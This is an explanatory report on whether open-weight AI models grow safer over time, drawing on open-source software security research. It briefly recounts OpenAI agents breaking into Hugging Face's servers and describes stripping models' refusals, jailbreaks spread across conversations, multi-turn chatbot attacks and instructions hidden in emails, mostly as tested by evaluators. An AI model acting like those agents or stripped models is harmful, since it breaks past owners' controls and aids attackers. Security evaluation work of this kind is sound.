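# Open AI models: near-term vulnerability, long-term security, and whether defences can catch up

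## What is an open AI model, and what would make one secure?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Many of the best-known AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model and customers use it over the internet. Researchers and developers disagree about how open release affects security. Some argue that an open model is more exposed to misuse than a closed one because nobody can monitor how people use it, cut them off or take it back, and that it stays more exposed at least until researchers find safeguards that last. Others, borrowing an argument from open-source software, expect many outside researchers to find and fix flaws that a single company would miss, so that open models become safer over time and perhaps safer than closed ones.

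Both views had prominent backers in the summer of 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues that a broad community can examine and improve open models, find their weaknesses and build safeguards. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The letter also concedes "real and distinct risks", because the weights leave the developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days. He denied wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

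Both sides have a financial interest. Anthropic sells closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on. But according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI also offer mostly closed models, and both signed.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large file of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. When a user types a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines those with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. Changing the weights changes the answers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight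 model as of July 2026.

The developer sets the weights through training rather than by hand. This involves running an enormous quantity of text through the model and, at each step, adjusting the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

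Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller scale, adjusting the finished weights with new examples. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that this needs little data and computing compared with the original training. Some variants are cheaper still. Low-rank adaptation, for example, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. Developers fine-tune open models to handle minority languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes. A person can also fine-tune a model on examples of harmful requests followed by helpful answers until it stops refusing such requests. Altering a downloaded model's weights so that its safeguards stop working is called tampering.

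Anyone can download an open model, but running it may require expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues worked out that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised Nvidia chips, even in compressed form. At roughly $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $200,000, before the cost of servers. By contrast, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Those who cannot buy the hardware can often rent it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some current models also need specialised machines while others fit on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones, such as GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, are Chinese.

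### Open-weight, open-source and closed

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, which the developer can monitor, update and withdraw. Bengio and colleagues describe degrees of closedness, from models no outsider can use, to chat applications, to services that other companies' software can call. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but the customers never receive the weights.

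The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights but usually keeps the training data and training code private. An open-source model, in the stricter sense, also comes with code, documentation and data, under a licence that lets people use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. People often confuse the two terms. Many call Meta's Llama models open source, for example, but the licence restricts what users may do, and Meta released the code for running the models but not for training them. Specialists also disagree on exactly what open source requires. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition for software, published one for AI in 2024 that requires the full code but only detailed information about the training data, since developers cannot always lawfully release the data itself.

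Whether a developer also publishes the training data and code hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse a model, because the weights and a way to run them are enough. It matters more to people scrutinising the model. They can run it, probe it and look inside it with the weights alone, but the data and code also let them investigate why it behaves as it does. Arguments based on the record of open-source software therefore apply less fully to a model whose developer published only the weights.

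Closed models can also become open against their owners' wishes. A thief who copied the weights of a leading closed model would have everything a legitimate download of an open model provides, and probably a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they judged that some developers' defences may not hold against sophisticated attackers.

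### Two kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are in the model's weights. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations and on human ratings of its answers so that it refuses, for example, to give bomb-making instructions. They also collect jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past such refusals, and train the model to resist them. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

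Other safeguards are part of the service around the model. One filter scans each request before it reaches the model, and another scans the answer before it reaches the user. Staff can read logs, limit how much an account may ask, and close it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. Such monitoring can catch misuse that refusals miss. For example, one known jailbreak splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Someone reviewing the account can see all of these conversations, while the model has access to only one at a time.

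A downloaded model includes the refusals trained into its weights, but not the filters, logs and account bans on the company's servers. Whoever runs the copy can add their own filters, and a bank that offers an open model to its customers probably will, but nobody can force them to. DeepSeek, for example, can monitor requests and block users when it sells access to its V3 model through its own service, but it can't do either when someone runs the same weights at home.

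Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model the safeguards "are gone" and "effectively meaningless". This is correct for filters and bans, but refusals are part of the model file, and many users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove them. Bengio and colleagues accept this but worry about the highly motivated minority, who can remove refusals far more easily from an open model than from a closed one.

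The developer also cannot take back a release. Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing models, can delete a model from its site. This is a real obstacle for casual users, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

### Security, exposure and risk

In arguments about openness, "secure" can mean that a system has few flaws, that attackers are unlikely to succeed, or that a successful attack would do little damage. *Increased security through open source* (Hoepman and Jacobs, 2007) separates these three meanings, and its definitions can be applied to AI with some care.

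- **Security** is the number of flaws in a system and how severe they are, where severity means how much an attacker gains by using one.
- **Exposure** is the likelihood of a successful attack. It depends on the flaws, but also on whether attackers know about them, how hard they are to use and how attractive the target is.
- **Risk** combines exposure with the damage that a successful attack would do.

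Suppose a company publishes the source code of a program that has ten flaws. The program still has ten flaws, so its security hasn't changed. Its exposure has probably gone up, because attackers can now read the code and look for the flaws. The risk depends on how much harm an attack could do, which is greater if the program runs a hospital than if it runs a hobbyist's blog. Hoepman and Jacobs expect the rise in exposure to be short and the long-run gain in security to outweigh it.

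An exploit is working code, or a specially built input, that uses a software flaw to do something the owner did not allow. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who install it.

The comparison with software is weaker when it comes to patching. A jailbreak resembles an exploit, and the nearest thing to a patch is a new set of weights trained to resist it. The developer of a closed model can replace the weights on its own servers, which gives every customer the fix, but the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. Most users of ordinary software have a reason to install a patch, because they are the potential victims, as when a hospital runs a flawed program. But someone who downloads a model to misuse it is putting other people at risk, not himself. He has no reason to install a patch that restores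 the model's refusals, and he may well have removed them himself.

The risk of releasing an open model also has to be judged against a baseline. If an existing open model already gives a would-be attacker the same help, another release of similar ability may change little. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technologies. The idea is reasonable, but marginal risk is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues also point out that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a long series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one.

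### Whose security?

The definitions leave open what it is that should be secure, and the two sides often have different things in mind.

Security may refer to how many flaws the released model itself has, and how easily someone can tamper with it or trick it. This matters to businesses as well as the public, because a company that builds a product on an open model inherits the model's weaknesses.

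Openness may make later models more secure, even if nobody repairs the copies already released. Researchers who analyse an open model can publish what they find, and developers can use those findings to build better models. This must be mostly what the signatories of the July letter mean when they write of improving models over time. The findings can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious users may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

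Security can also mean protecting the outside world, such as the hospitals, software and people that someone could use the model to attack or defend. Amodei's worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons concern this kind of security. A model with no flaws in the ordinary engineering sense could still make the world less safe if it were good at breaking into computer systems and available to everyone.

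Releasing a model's weights can leave the model more exposed to misuse while also helping to protect others. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. To investigate, Hugging Face's staff needed an AI model to analyse large volumes of real attack commands. They tried closed models first, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The Stack reported that they then ran the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face added in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this kept the attacker's data and credentials from leaving its systems. GLM 5.2 was useful to the defenders because it had no provider's filter, but an intruder could have downloaded the same unfiltered model. Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models, said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted ones. A single incident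 cannot show whether the added exposure to misuse or the added protection is usually larger.

Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* quotes Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". They very likely carry more exposure, but risk also depends on how much damage a model can do, and a weak model does not become dangerous because its weights are public. Amodei's written position is more cautious than Princen's, since he wants testing to settle whether open models pose an increased risk. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (a signatory of the July letter), made the opposite case to Cybernews, arguing that people can fix the flaws they can see. Those fixes reach only users who choose to install the next version, and anyone who prefers the old version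 can keep using it.

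## Did publishing source code make ordinary software safer over time?

People who expect open models to grow safer often point to open-source software. Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program. Some developers publish it for anyone to read and change, while others keep it private and sell only the finished program. Researchers have argued for decades about which practice leaves users safer, and in the 2000s they began to measure how long flaws survive. The comparison with AI is loose because a person can read source code but not a list of weights.

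### From ciphers to source code

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and that an enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". Only the key, a short secret that users can change, should need hiding. An army that loses a cipher machine can then issue new keys instead of having to invent a new method. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, and engineers built the security of third-generation mobile phone networks on published standards.

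Kerckhoffs was concerned with designs. A modern program can have a sound design and still contain many coding errors, so whether to publish the code as well is a separate question. Specialists disagreed about it when Hoepman and Jacobs took it up and answered "absolutely!"

They relied on Linus's law. Eric Raymond, a programmer and essayist, stated it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* and named it after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Hoepman and Jacobs word it as "Given enough eyeballs, bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read the code, each bug will be obvious to somebody.

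Publishing source code exposes a program's existing flaws to attackers straight away, but users can read the code too. Some find flaws and send patches to a central repository, from which everyone else can install them. Different users tend to notice different flaws, so together they remove many. Hoepman and Jacobs cite a 2001 article by Witten, Landwehr and Caloyannides as evidence that open-source projects released patches almost twice as fast as closed ones. Hoepman and Jacobs also expect programmers to write better code when strangers can see it, because sloppy work would damage their reputation.

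They argue that the exposure of closed-source software looks low but rises over time. Attackers can find flaws without the source by using disassemblers, which turn a finished program back into something a person can follow. Only the vendor can fix the program, and it may take months or have gone out of business. On this account, a closed program eventually becomes about as exposed as an open one was on its first day, and its users are still waiting for patches.

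### The objections, and an exception

Hoepman and Jacobs list seven objections to their own position. Open code gives attackers useful information. Reviewers can usually find the errors in a published design, but code will still contain bugs however hard they look. Defenders have to patch every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Users who download a finished program can't be sure that it matches the reviewed source. Perhaps nobody qualified will bother to read the code, though attackers surely will. A malicious volunteer can add a back door, a hidden way into the system, as someone tried to do with Linux in November 2003. And many projects accept help from anyone, whatever their skill.

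They dismiss the last two as complaints about how people run projects, since a closed project run the same way would be just as insecure. That is logically sound, but in practice open projects do take more contributions from strangers. They answer the first objection by arguing that closed source tends to leak. Code for Diebold's voting machines had spread on the internet, and researchers who read it found serious flaws. Part of the Windows NT source had also become public, and someone published an exploit based on it within days. But the Windows exploit also suggests that having the source helped attackers a good deal.

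Hoepman and Jacobs give their weakest reply to the objection that nobody will look at the published code. They mostly just expect that producers will check it more thoroughly, and that users will do so if the producers don't.

They also restrict the argument to general-purpose computers. For embedded systems, meaning software built into devices, "different considerations may apply", because the owners usually can't patch it easily. They don't elaborate, but the reason follows from their argument. The fall in exposure depends on people installing patches. Where they can't, publication increases exposure early on, and little offsets that increase apart from better code in the next device. Downloaded copies of an AI model look more like embedded systems than general-purpose computers in this respect, because their developer cannot update them.

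### When hiding helps the defender

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to explain when secrecy works. He compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well stop the first intruder, but if he survives and tells his friends, later intruders will walk around it.

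Hiding a defence works best against a first attack, so its value depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they can tell one another. A burglar at a military base gets one attempt and may not come back. Someone attacking a popular program can buy a copy, try thousands of attacks at home, and post the one that works. Swire reports that US military computers were facing more than 10,000 attacks a month. When attacks are this frequent, attackers soon find hidden defences, and a defender needs defences that work even when attackers know about them.

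Patching also makes secrecy harder to keep. To repair a flaw in millions of copies, a company has to send the repair to millions of people, and some of them will work out what the flaw was.

Swire then considers the effect over time. Disclosure can push a vendor to repair the system, which makes later attacks harder. But if the defenders have already patched everything they can and a flaw remains, disclosure teaches more attackers how to use it "without suggesting any improvements in the defense". The value of disclosure therefore depends on whether defenders can act on the information. This is close to Hoepman and Jacobs's exception for embedded systems, though their argument is different.

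### Anderson's symmetry result

Both accounts leave open how large the two effects are. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that they are exactly equal in an idealised case. He started from reliability growth models, which engineers use to predict how a program's failure rate falls as people test it.

Suppose a program has many bugs, and each random test has a small chance *r* of setting off a particular one. The chance that nobody has found that bug after *t* tests is e^(−*rt*). Testers fix each bug when they find it. The expected number of failures on the next test, *E*, is then the sum of *r* × e^(−*rt*) over all the original bugs. (When failures are rare, this is practically the same as the probability of a failure.)

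Each term in that sum shrinks exponentially, but the sum as a whole shrinks much more slowly, because testers find the easy bugs first and leave the hard ones behind. Over a wide range of *t* it comes to

*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* is a constant that reflects how good the code was to begin with. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.

The formula follows from the mix of bugs in a well-tested program. Anderson, building on earlier work with Brady and Ball, shows that the number of bugs with a rate near *r* is proportional to 1/*r*, so about as many bugs take 100 to 1,000 hours to appear as take 1,000 to 10,000. Multiplying that density, *K*/*r*, by each bug's contribution, *r* × e^(−*rt*), gives *K* × e^(−*rt*), because the *r*'s cancel. Adding this up over all values of *r* gives *K*/*t*.

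Now suppose each bug is λ times harder to find without the source. If the developers test with the source and the attackers don't have it, the attackers' success rate drops to *K*/(λ*t*), so closing the source helps. But if the testers also lack the source, *t* hours of testing achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours would with it. That leaves λ times as much for attackers to find, but they are λ times slower at finding it, so the two factors cancel and the rate is *K*/*t* again.

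Suppose a program gets 10,000 hours of testing and λ is 5, the top of a range for mature systems that Anderson quoted in a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. If the source is open, the attacker faces a program with 10,000 hours of effective testing. If it is closed, the testing was worth only 2,000 hours, so five times as much is left to find, but the attacker works at a fifth of the speed.

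A closed vendor's own staff have the source. Anderson replies that a few dozen employees may test a product for a year, but tens of thousands of users then test it without the source, and their testing soon outweighs the employees' work even if λ is as high as 100. The result therefore depends on outsiders doing most of the effective testing. A vendor with a large and capable internal security team could keep the advantage of secrecy without losing much on testing.

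The same formula applies to Hoepman and Jacobs's case, a closed program whose owner publishes the source. Using the numbers above, exposure jumps fivefold on the day of publication and takes another 8,000 hours of open testing to return to its earlier level. If the owner had kept the source closed, 8,000 hours of ordinary testing would have lowered exposure further. The opened program's exposure therefore gets ever closer to the closed program's but never falls below it, unless something the model leaves out, such as more testers or better programmers, lowers it further.

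### What breaks the symmetry

In the later paper, Anderson explains that the theorem assumes the program has enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent, people find them at random, and developers fix them at once. He wanted to direct attention to where these assumptions fail in real systems, and he never claimed that they hold there.

Some of those failures favour openness. Programmers may take more care when others will read their work, which lowers *K*. Users of open software may be better at reporting problems, which makes each hour of testing more productive. In Anderson's experience, vendors of closed software often kept quiet about bugs until bad publicity forced them to act. He and his colleagues once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

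He checks how much this matters by comparing Windows and Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year at the time, though Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users. If more users mean more testing, Windows should have been ten to twenty times more reliable. It wasn't, so he infers that better code and better testing made up the difference for Linux. The comparison is crude because the number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities.

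Other failures favour attackers. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, so they may neglect dull parts of the code, such as the software that runs a smartcard reader, while a hostile government can concentrate on those parts. Rare bugs are a more basic problem. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours on average to appear. An attacker will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly a thousand, which leaves about a 99.9% chance that the attacker's bug is not among them.

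Bugs can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. For some twenty years, banks had protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few outsiders paid attention to, which limited the devices' exposure but didn't improve them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

The formula describes a long-run balance, but timing also matters. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can search the Linux source to see whether it applies, while checking Windows takes more work. Both attackers and defenders can use this easier access, and who gains depends on how quickly developers produce a patch and users install it.

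### How long flaws survived

*Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 paper by the security consultant Eric Rescorla, found little evidence that software became steadily safer with age. Rescorla examined how often people reported flaws in a given piece of software as it got older. If they were using up a limited stock of flaws, reports should have become rarer, but he couldn't rule out that the rate stayed constant for years. Of the four operating systems he studied, only one, a version of Red Hat Linux, showed a decline, which he thought might have other causes.

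In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this again with better data. They chose OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long put security first, and started with the version of May 1998. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years and fifteen releases, then searched the public history of the code by hand to find when each one entered the code and when it was fixed.

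Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 had been there from the start, and developers had not touched 61% of the final version's code since 1998. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that reports slowed from about one every 20 days at the beginning to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws. But half of the flaws found had lasted at least 2.6 years.

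This is real evidence of improvement, but it has limits. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws, and reports would also have dropped if searchers had lost interest. They chose OpenBSD as a favourable case, reasoning that if its flaws showed no decline, less careful projects would presumably show none either. The decline they found tells us less about those projects than finding no decline would have. The study also had no closed system for comparison, so it can't show that openness caused the decline.

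A longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, reached a similar conclusion. Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020, covering 263 and 1,630 vulnerabilities respectively. Both became less vulnerable over time, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. Relative to its size, Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities as OpenBSD, even though people found and fixed them sooner.

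Evidence from a wider range of projects is less encouraging. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects, from the commit (a recorded change to the code) that introduced each flaw to the one that fixed it. They had to automate the estimates, so they first checked their method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced.

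The average flaw lasted about four years. The average was about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt traffic. The average age of flaws when developers fixed them rose by about 43 days each year.

Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it less likely that lifetimes had grown because developers were adding few new flaws, leaving only old ones to find. If that were the reason, young flaws should have become scarcer, changing the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, but the distribution stretched and kept its shape. More encouragingly, the flaws were younger on average than the code around them, and in some projects, including Chromium, the gap was widening, which suggests that the oldest code may be maturing.

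These findings are compatible because the studies looked at different things. Ozment and Schechter followed a fixed body of old code as people gradually removed its flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked at whole projects, which keep adding new code that brings new flaws, so a user who installs the latest version gets new flaws along with the fixes. Anderson had warned that new features could cancel out the gains from fixing old bugs.

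Better tools did not change the pattern in any obvious way. Open-source developers began widely using modern fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail, in about 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of Linux's memory-related flaws to rise briefly as fuzzers found old ones, and then to drop, but they saw neither change. Fuzzing did lead to fixes for more than 3,000 Linux bugs, though most of these never received an official vulnerability number and so were not included in the data.

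### Heartbleed and xz

Averages can't show whether anyone was reading a particular piece of code. Two famous cases can, at least in part.

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. The code failed to check that the length stated in a request matched its real length, so anyone on the internet could send a server a tiny message and get back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. An outside contributor had written the code, and an OpenSSL developer had reviewed and accepted it. The code was open to public inspection for more than two years before a Google researcher and a team at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found the flaw.

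That was quick for OpenSSL, given the seven-year average. The project protected a large share of the world's web traffic with about one full-time developer and roughly $2,000 a year in donations. Large companies relied on the library, and apparently each assumed that someone else was checking it. Anderson, drawing on work by the economist Hal Varian, had described this problem twelve years earlier. When security depends on everyone's combined effort, each user has a reason to leave the work to others, so less gets done than would be best for all of them. After Heartbleed, technology companies pledged several million dollars through the Linux Foundation to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

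The xz case, ten years later, was a deliberate attack. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and one unpaid volunteer had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began making useful contributions in 2021, gradually won his trust and became a co-maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden back door that could have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers through their remote login service.

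Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer testing database software, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning in March 2024, before the back door reached most of the stable Linux versions that businesses use.

Freund didn't work on xz, and he could trace the problem into its code because the code was open, which supporters of open source can cite in its favour. But he was investigating a slow login, and no reviewer had caught the back door by reading the source. Jia Tan had put the script that activated it only in the packages that people download, not in the public repository. This is a version of Hoepman and Jacobs's worry that the program may not match the reviewed source. A less clumsy back door might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

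### Who looks, and who installs the fix

Across these cases, the improvement seems to depend on somebody having the time and a reason to look for flaws. OpenBSD's developers had audited its code extensively for security before Ozment and Schechter's study began. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla (the project behind Firefox) and Apache Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because more people produce more fixes, though a rise in reported flaws could also have drawn more people in. Google pays people to work on Chromium, whose flaws lasted less than a third as long as OpenSSL's. But part of that gap comes from Chromium's younger code, and Alexopoulos and colleagues warn against comparing projects on lifetimes alone.

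A fix in the source code also protects nobody until users install it. All three studies of flaw lifetimes measure only until developers repair the code or release the patch, because researchers rarely know when each user installs it. The studies therefore understate how long people were exposed.

Users can have good reasons to delay installing a patch, since it may stop an important system from working, but the delay is dangerous. Anderson wrote in the mid-2000s that most attacks over networks used flaws for which a patch already existed, and that the pattern of attacks would change radically if everyone installed patches immediately. He also relayed what he called a "disturbing argument" by Rescorla that if a program has a very large number of unrelated flaws, fixing one barely makes it harder to attack, while publishing the fix makes every unpatched copy trivial to attack. Ozment and Schechter's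 results are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that OpenBSD's stock of old flaws was shrinking, but this does not help people whose devices cannot be patched.

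## Why are open models more exposed after release, and does the exposure end?

Even companies that release open models accept that people can misuse them more easily than closed ones. The disagreement is about how long this lasts. Hoepman and Jacobs expected the exposure of newly opened software to fall as users found its flaws and installed patches. An open model's exposure would fall in the same way only if the model had some equivalent of patches.

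### What the developer gives up

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up its filters, its monitoring and its power to ban users. The trained refusals come with the download, but people can undo them. Refusal training usually happens late, after the model has learned from an enormous quantity of text. It changes how the model responds to dangerous requests but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything new. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers reversed such training cheaply. In one of them, the researchers did this to a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers. Closed models are therefore not immune, but their developers can check what customers submit for training or stop offering the service.

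Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless data sometimes erodes them. A clinic that adapts a model to write medical notes might weaken the model's safeguards without noticing. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Z.ai has a commercial interest in open release, which makes its admissions about the risks somewhat more credible.

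Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's refusals once and post the result, which people with no technical ability can then download. The difficulty of the tampering hardly matters after that, because ordinary users only have to find the altered copy and run it. The largest models are still hard to run because of the hardware they need, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

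The developer can't see how people use downloaded copies of a model, so it can't trace an incident back to a user. People can also strip out any hidden marks meant to identify text or images as AI-generated. This makes misuse harder to stop and makes it very hard to tell whether misuse is falling. Ozment and Schechter could count the flaws reported in OpenBSD, but nobody keeps a comparable record for these models.

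The developer of an open model cannot take back a release, so it has to rely heavily on the tests it ran beforehand, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct a misjudgement the next day. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

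A released model may become more dangerous than it was when the developer tested it. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who thinks much of the danger lies in the software around a model. This software, called a harness, lets the model open files, run programs and carry out long tasks by itself. Someone could write a better harness next year and use it with the same weights.

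### How quickly people remove refusals

In May 2026 the Financial Times, working with the AI safety testing company Alice, removed the refusals from Llama 3.3, one of Meta's open models, in less than ten minutes. The Irish Times, which carried the story as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reported that the journalists used free software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original refused, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a poison-gas attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

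The software's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since he released it the year before, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Both counts come from him, and he has a reason to advertise his work. One person can also download many models, or the same model repeatedly, so far fewer than 13 million people may have downloaded them, though even a small fraction of that number would be a lot of people.

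Other counts also show an increase. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. By October 2026, CBS News had found more than 8,000 under the same label. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an altered version of this kind.

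These figures show that altered models are plentiful and easy to get, but they are much weaker evidence of how much harm people do with them. NPR's examples of misuse are anecdotes: accounts on X that said they had made pornography, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls and was recommended the software. Models that don't refuse also have legitimate uses. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots.

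Google responded that the removal of refusals is a known challenge for all open models, and that it evaluates its models carefully before launch. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company does not release a model it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. Neither company claimed that the refusals would hold. Their case for release depends on the models being too weak to do grave damage even with their refusals removed. That may well be true of Llama 3.3, but it becomes harder to maintain as open models improve.

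### Open models that seldom refuse

Some open models will help with attacks before anyone has altered them. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it.

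A US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a more mixed result when it tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help with hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But the model refused none of ten long tasks that involved building an exploit for a known flaw without an openly malicious purpose.

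GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests, but its refusals seem to depend on whether the user admits to bad intentions, and a criminal can avoid mentioning them. CAISI also found that the model answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. All of these tests used the model as Z.ai published it, so CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

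Open release doesn't fully explain the gap between these models, because developers also make different choices about what to refuse. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports a test of ten models on tasks that included demonstrating a software flaw and writing an exploit for it. Five of the seven closed models refused every such request. The three open models refused hardly any. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten and GLM-5.3 refused none. But one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, also helped with most of these requests. When asked to demonstrate a flaw, it refused 6 of 157 lower-risk requests and 35 of 273 higher-risk ones. The five strict models refused even the lower-risk requests, which must frustrate people trying to protect their own software.

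Closed models can have weak safeguards too. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI, another non-profit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed model can therefore be highly exposed at release, but its developer can act to reduce that exposure afterwards.

### Attacks on businesses that use open models

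An open model can also put the business that runs it at risk. Suppose a bank builds a customer service chatbot on one. The bank doesn't want to misuse the model, but a customer might trick the chatbot into revealing private data or writing something harmful under the bank's name.

Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested eight open models from American, Chinese and European developers for this kind of weakness. It used automated attacks, some sent as a single message and others spread over a conversation. The longer attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as the single-message ones. Their success rates ranged from 25.86% against Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% against Mistral Large 2.

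Cisco sells the sort of product it recommends, so it benefits from alarming results. It also included no closed model in the comparison, so the figures can't show that openness makes a chatbot easier to trick. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and the most resistant was also the smallest, so the range of results may reflect more than the quality of the safeguards. The study does show that a business can't assume an open model is ready for the public as downloaded. Cisco's researchers suggest that Meta, for example, expects businesses to add their own protections.

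CAISI's assessment does include closed models. It tested whether instructions hidden in an email, calendar entry or document could make a model carry out an attacker's task while working for someone else. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. Against attacks that CAISI's software developed for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones.

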